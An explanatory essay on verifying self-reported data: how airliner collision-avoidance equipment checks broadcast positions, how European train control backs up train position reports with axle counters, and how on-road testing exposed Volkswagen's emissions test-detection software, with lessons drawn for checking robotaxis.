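Airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment, known as TCAS or ACAS, that can tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It measures the distance by sending a radio signal to the other aircraft and timing the reply, which the transponder sends after a fixed delay. Many aircraft also broadcast their own positions, obtained by satellite navigation. *TCAS II use of ADS-B surveillance data through hybrid surveillance* (1999) proposed comparing a distant aircraft's broadcast position with a direct measurement and then relying on the broadcasts, to reduce crowding on the radio channel.

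ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, initially allowed a difference of 200 metres between an aircraft's measured distance and the distance calculated from its reported position. *Comparison of Active TCAS Slant Range Measurements with Interpolated Passive Position Reports* (Thompson, 2000) examined 20 encounters from flight tests in June 1999, and none exceeded the limit. Permitted variation in the transponder's reply time alone could produce an error of about 37 metres. The tests showed that true reports would pass, but they did not measure how many false ones the limit would catch.

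Honeywell's *Improved Hybrid Surveillance* (2012), based on a draft standard, gives looser limits of 290 metres in distance for the first check and 340 metres for later ones, 45 degrees in bearing and 100 feet in altitude. At a distance of 10 nautical miles, a 45-degree bearing error corresponds to a position error of about 14 kilometres. The check therefore allows little error in distance, which matters most for a collision, but a very large error in direction.

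Checks are more frequent when the danger is greater. Under the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *SLCAR Part 10D- Surveillance and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), which adopts ICAO's standard into national law, the equipment rechecks a distant aircraft every 10 to 60 seconds. Once an aircraft is near in altitude and either within three nautical miles or within a minute of getting that close, the equipment measures its distance directly every second. It can skip the checks if an aircraft declares a high-quality position and its radio signal is weak, because the weak signal is rough independent evidence that the aircraft is far away.

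Most of the reduction in interference comes from skipping low-risk checks. Honeywell's document cites simulations in which rechecking every broadcast still cut interference by about 17%, while skipping the checks on well-qualified distant aircraft cut it by up to 80%. It also notes a risk: relying on another aircraft's equipment adds a new way for the system to fail.

ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) allows the newest equipment to use only validated broadcasts when it generates instructions to pilots. It also describes a hazard the combined method had created, in which older equipment sometimes issued false instructions as it switched from broadcasts to its own measurements. Varying delays in the other aircraft's electronics caused this by making the broadcast position jump. A later ICAO paper reports a fix.

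Flight tests show that the comparison is still imperfect. In 2025, Sagetech Avionics flew a drone with prototype equipment towards a light aircraft and deliberately shifted some of the positions that the drone received (*Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance*). With a limit of 1,115 feet (340 metres), an error of 500 feet passed and one of 1,750 feet failed, as intended. But some unaltered positions also failed, several altered ones passed, and the system sometimes kept using a broadcast after it had failed the check. The drone's single antenna could not measure bearing, so the check lacked one of its usual comparisons.

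Ground radar can also check broadcasts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) describes a system that compares data from aircraft with radar tracks and flags significant differences. It works for one aircraft or a whole fleet and needs no extra equipment on board. A roadside lidar would check V2X messages in a similar way.

Driving differs from aviation in the precision a check needs and the cooperation it can rely on. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 350 metres in 1.4 seconds. A car at 15 metres a second covers about 20 metres in that time, so a tolerance scaled down for speed would still be too wide to show which lane the car was in. The aviation check also needs a transponder that replies, and pedestrians don't carry one. It tests only where an aircraft is, not what the aircraft has detected.

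### Trains that report their own positions

The European Train Control System's specifications have always allowed a line without detectors along the track. Each train reports its position and confirms its integrity, meaning that no wagons have come loose, and the control system uses these reports to keep trains apart. The ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ETCS Hybrid Train Detection* (2026) explains why the reports are not enough. If a train's radio connection drops or someone switches its equipment off, the control system stops receiving its reports, and the train may then move. If the control system itself crashes and restarts, it has no record of any trains.

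The group therefore keeps some trackside detection, mainly axle counters near the points, where trains change tracks and power and cables already exist. This costs a fraction of equipping the whole line. An axle counter at each end of a section counts the axles going in and out. The counts show only whether the section is occupied or clear, so the check has no tolerance in metres, and the section may be the entire stretch between two sets of points.

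Even this coarse check can reveal a "ghost train", which occupies the track without reporting. The check can also raise a false alarm, because a faulty detector can indicate a train where there is none. The most dangerous case is a ghost close behind a train that is reporting normally. The control system doesn't treat the track behind the reporting train as free until it has ruled out a ghost there.

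Trains that can't confirm they are complete may still run, but with longer gaps between them. Road authorities could similarly let a vehicle with unverified reports operate at lower speeds or in fewer places. The group also considers a driver's word that the train is complete too unreliable for most lines.

Some of the figures behind a train's report are hard to check from outside. UNISIG's *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), which covers the same train-control system, generally deals with performance that testers can measure at the interfaces between pieces of equipment. Its exceptions include clock accuracy and the age of a position measurement, both of which affect how much anyone should trust a reported position.

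A railway is much easier to monitor than a street because trains can't leave the track and normally enter a section only at its ends. Pedestrians, cyclists and cars can join a street almost anywhere. A road tunnel or the gate of a robotaxi depot is more like a section of track, so counting vehicles in and out there could show whether an operator's list of trips is complete.

### Diesel cars outside the laboratory

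Regulators used to test diesel cars' emissions on laboratory rollers, using a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, as ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes. Two of the cars were also tested on rollers at the California air regulator's laboratory, and one covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways.

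The university's team published its results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. With differences that large, the portable equipment used as the reference didn't have to be very accurate. Even if it had shown double the true emissions, the first car would still have emitted at least 7.5 times the limit.

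The check was also cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report an award of about $69,000, well below the $194,000 they had proposed. But nobody was required to run it, and the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), says chance played a major role in what happened. CAFEE also credits the California regulator with pursuing the findings. Without a regulator that could demand an explanation, Volkswagen might have dismissed the results as a problem with two cars.

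ICCT (2014) then analysed a wider set of road measurements from 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Europe was already preparing to add road tests to its approval process, and introduced them from 2017. In a later analysis of European diesel cars from before that change, ICCT found suspicious emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, which it took as a sign of prohibited software. ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, so the figures do not prove that any one car had such software, but laboratory approval tests had evidently missed a widespread problem.

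A robotaxi operator could likewise tune its cars to a known test track or a fixed set of scenarios, so the case for unannounced checks on ordinary roads applies here too. But outside testers have less access to a robotaxi. The researchers could take a car anywhere and attach their own instruments to its exhaust pipe, while a robotaxi stays under its operator's control. A tester can book a ride and carry a satellite receiver to check the car's speed and position, but can't get the object list.

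Excess emissions also continue for as long as the engine runs in the same way, so testing a few cars on a few trips was enough to reveal them. Perception errors may be far rarer. A 4,000-kilometre drive at 80 km/h takes 50 hours. If a robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian once every 10,000 hours on average, that drive has about a 0.5% chance of including the failure.
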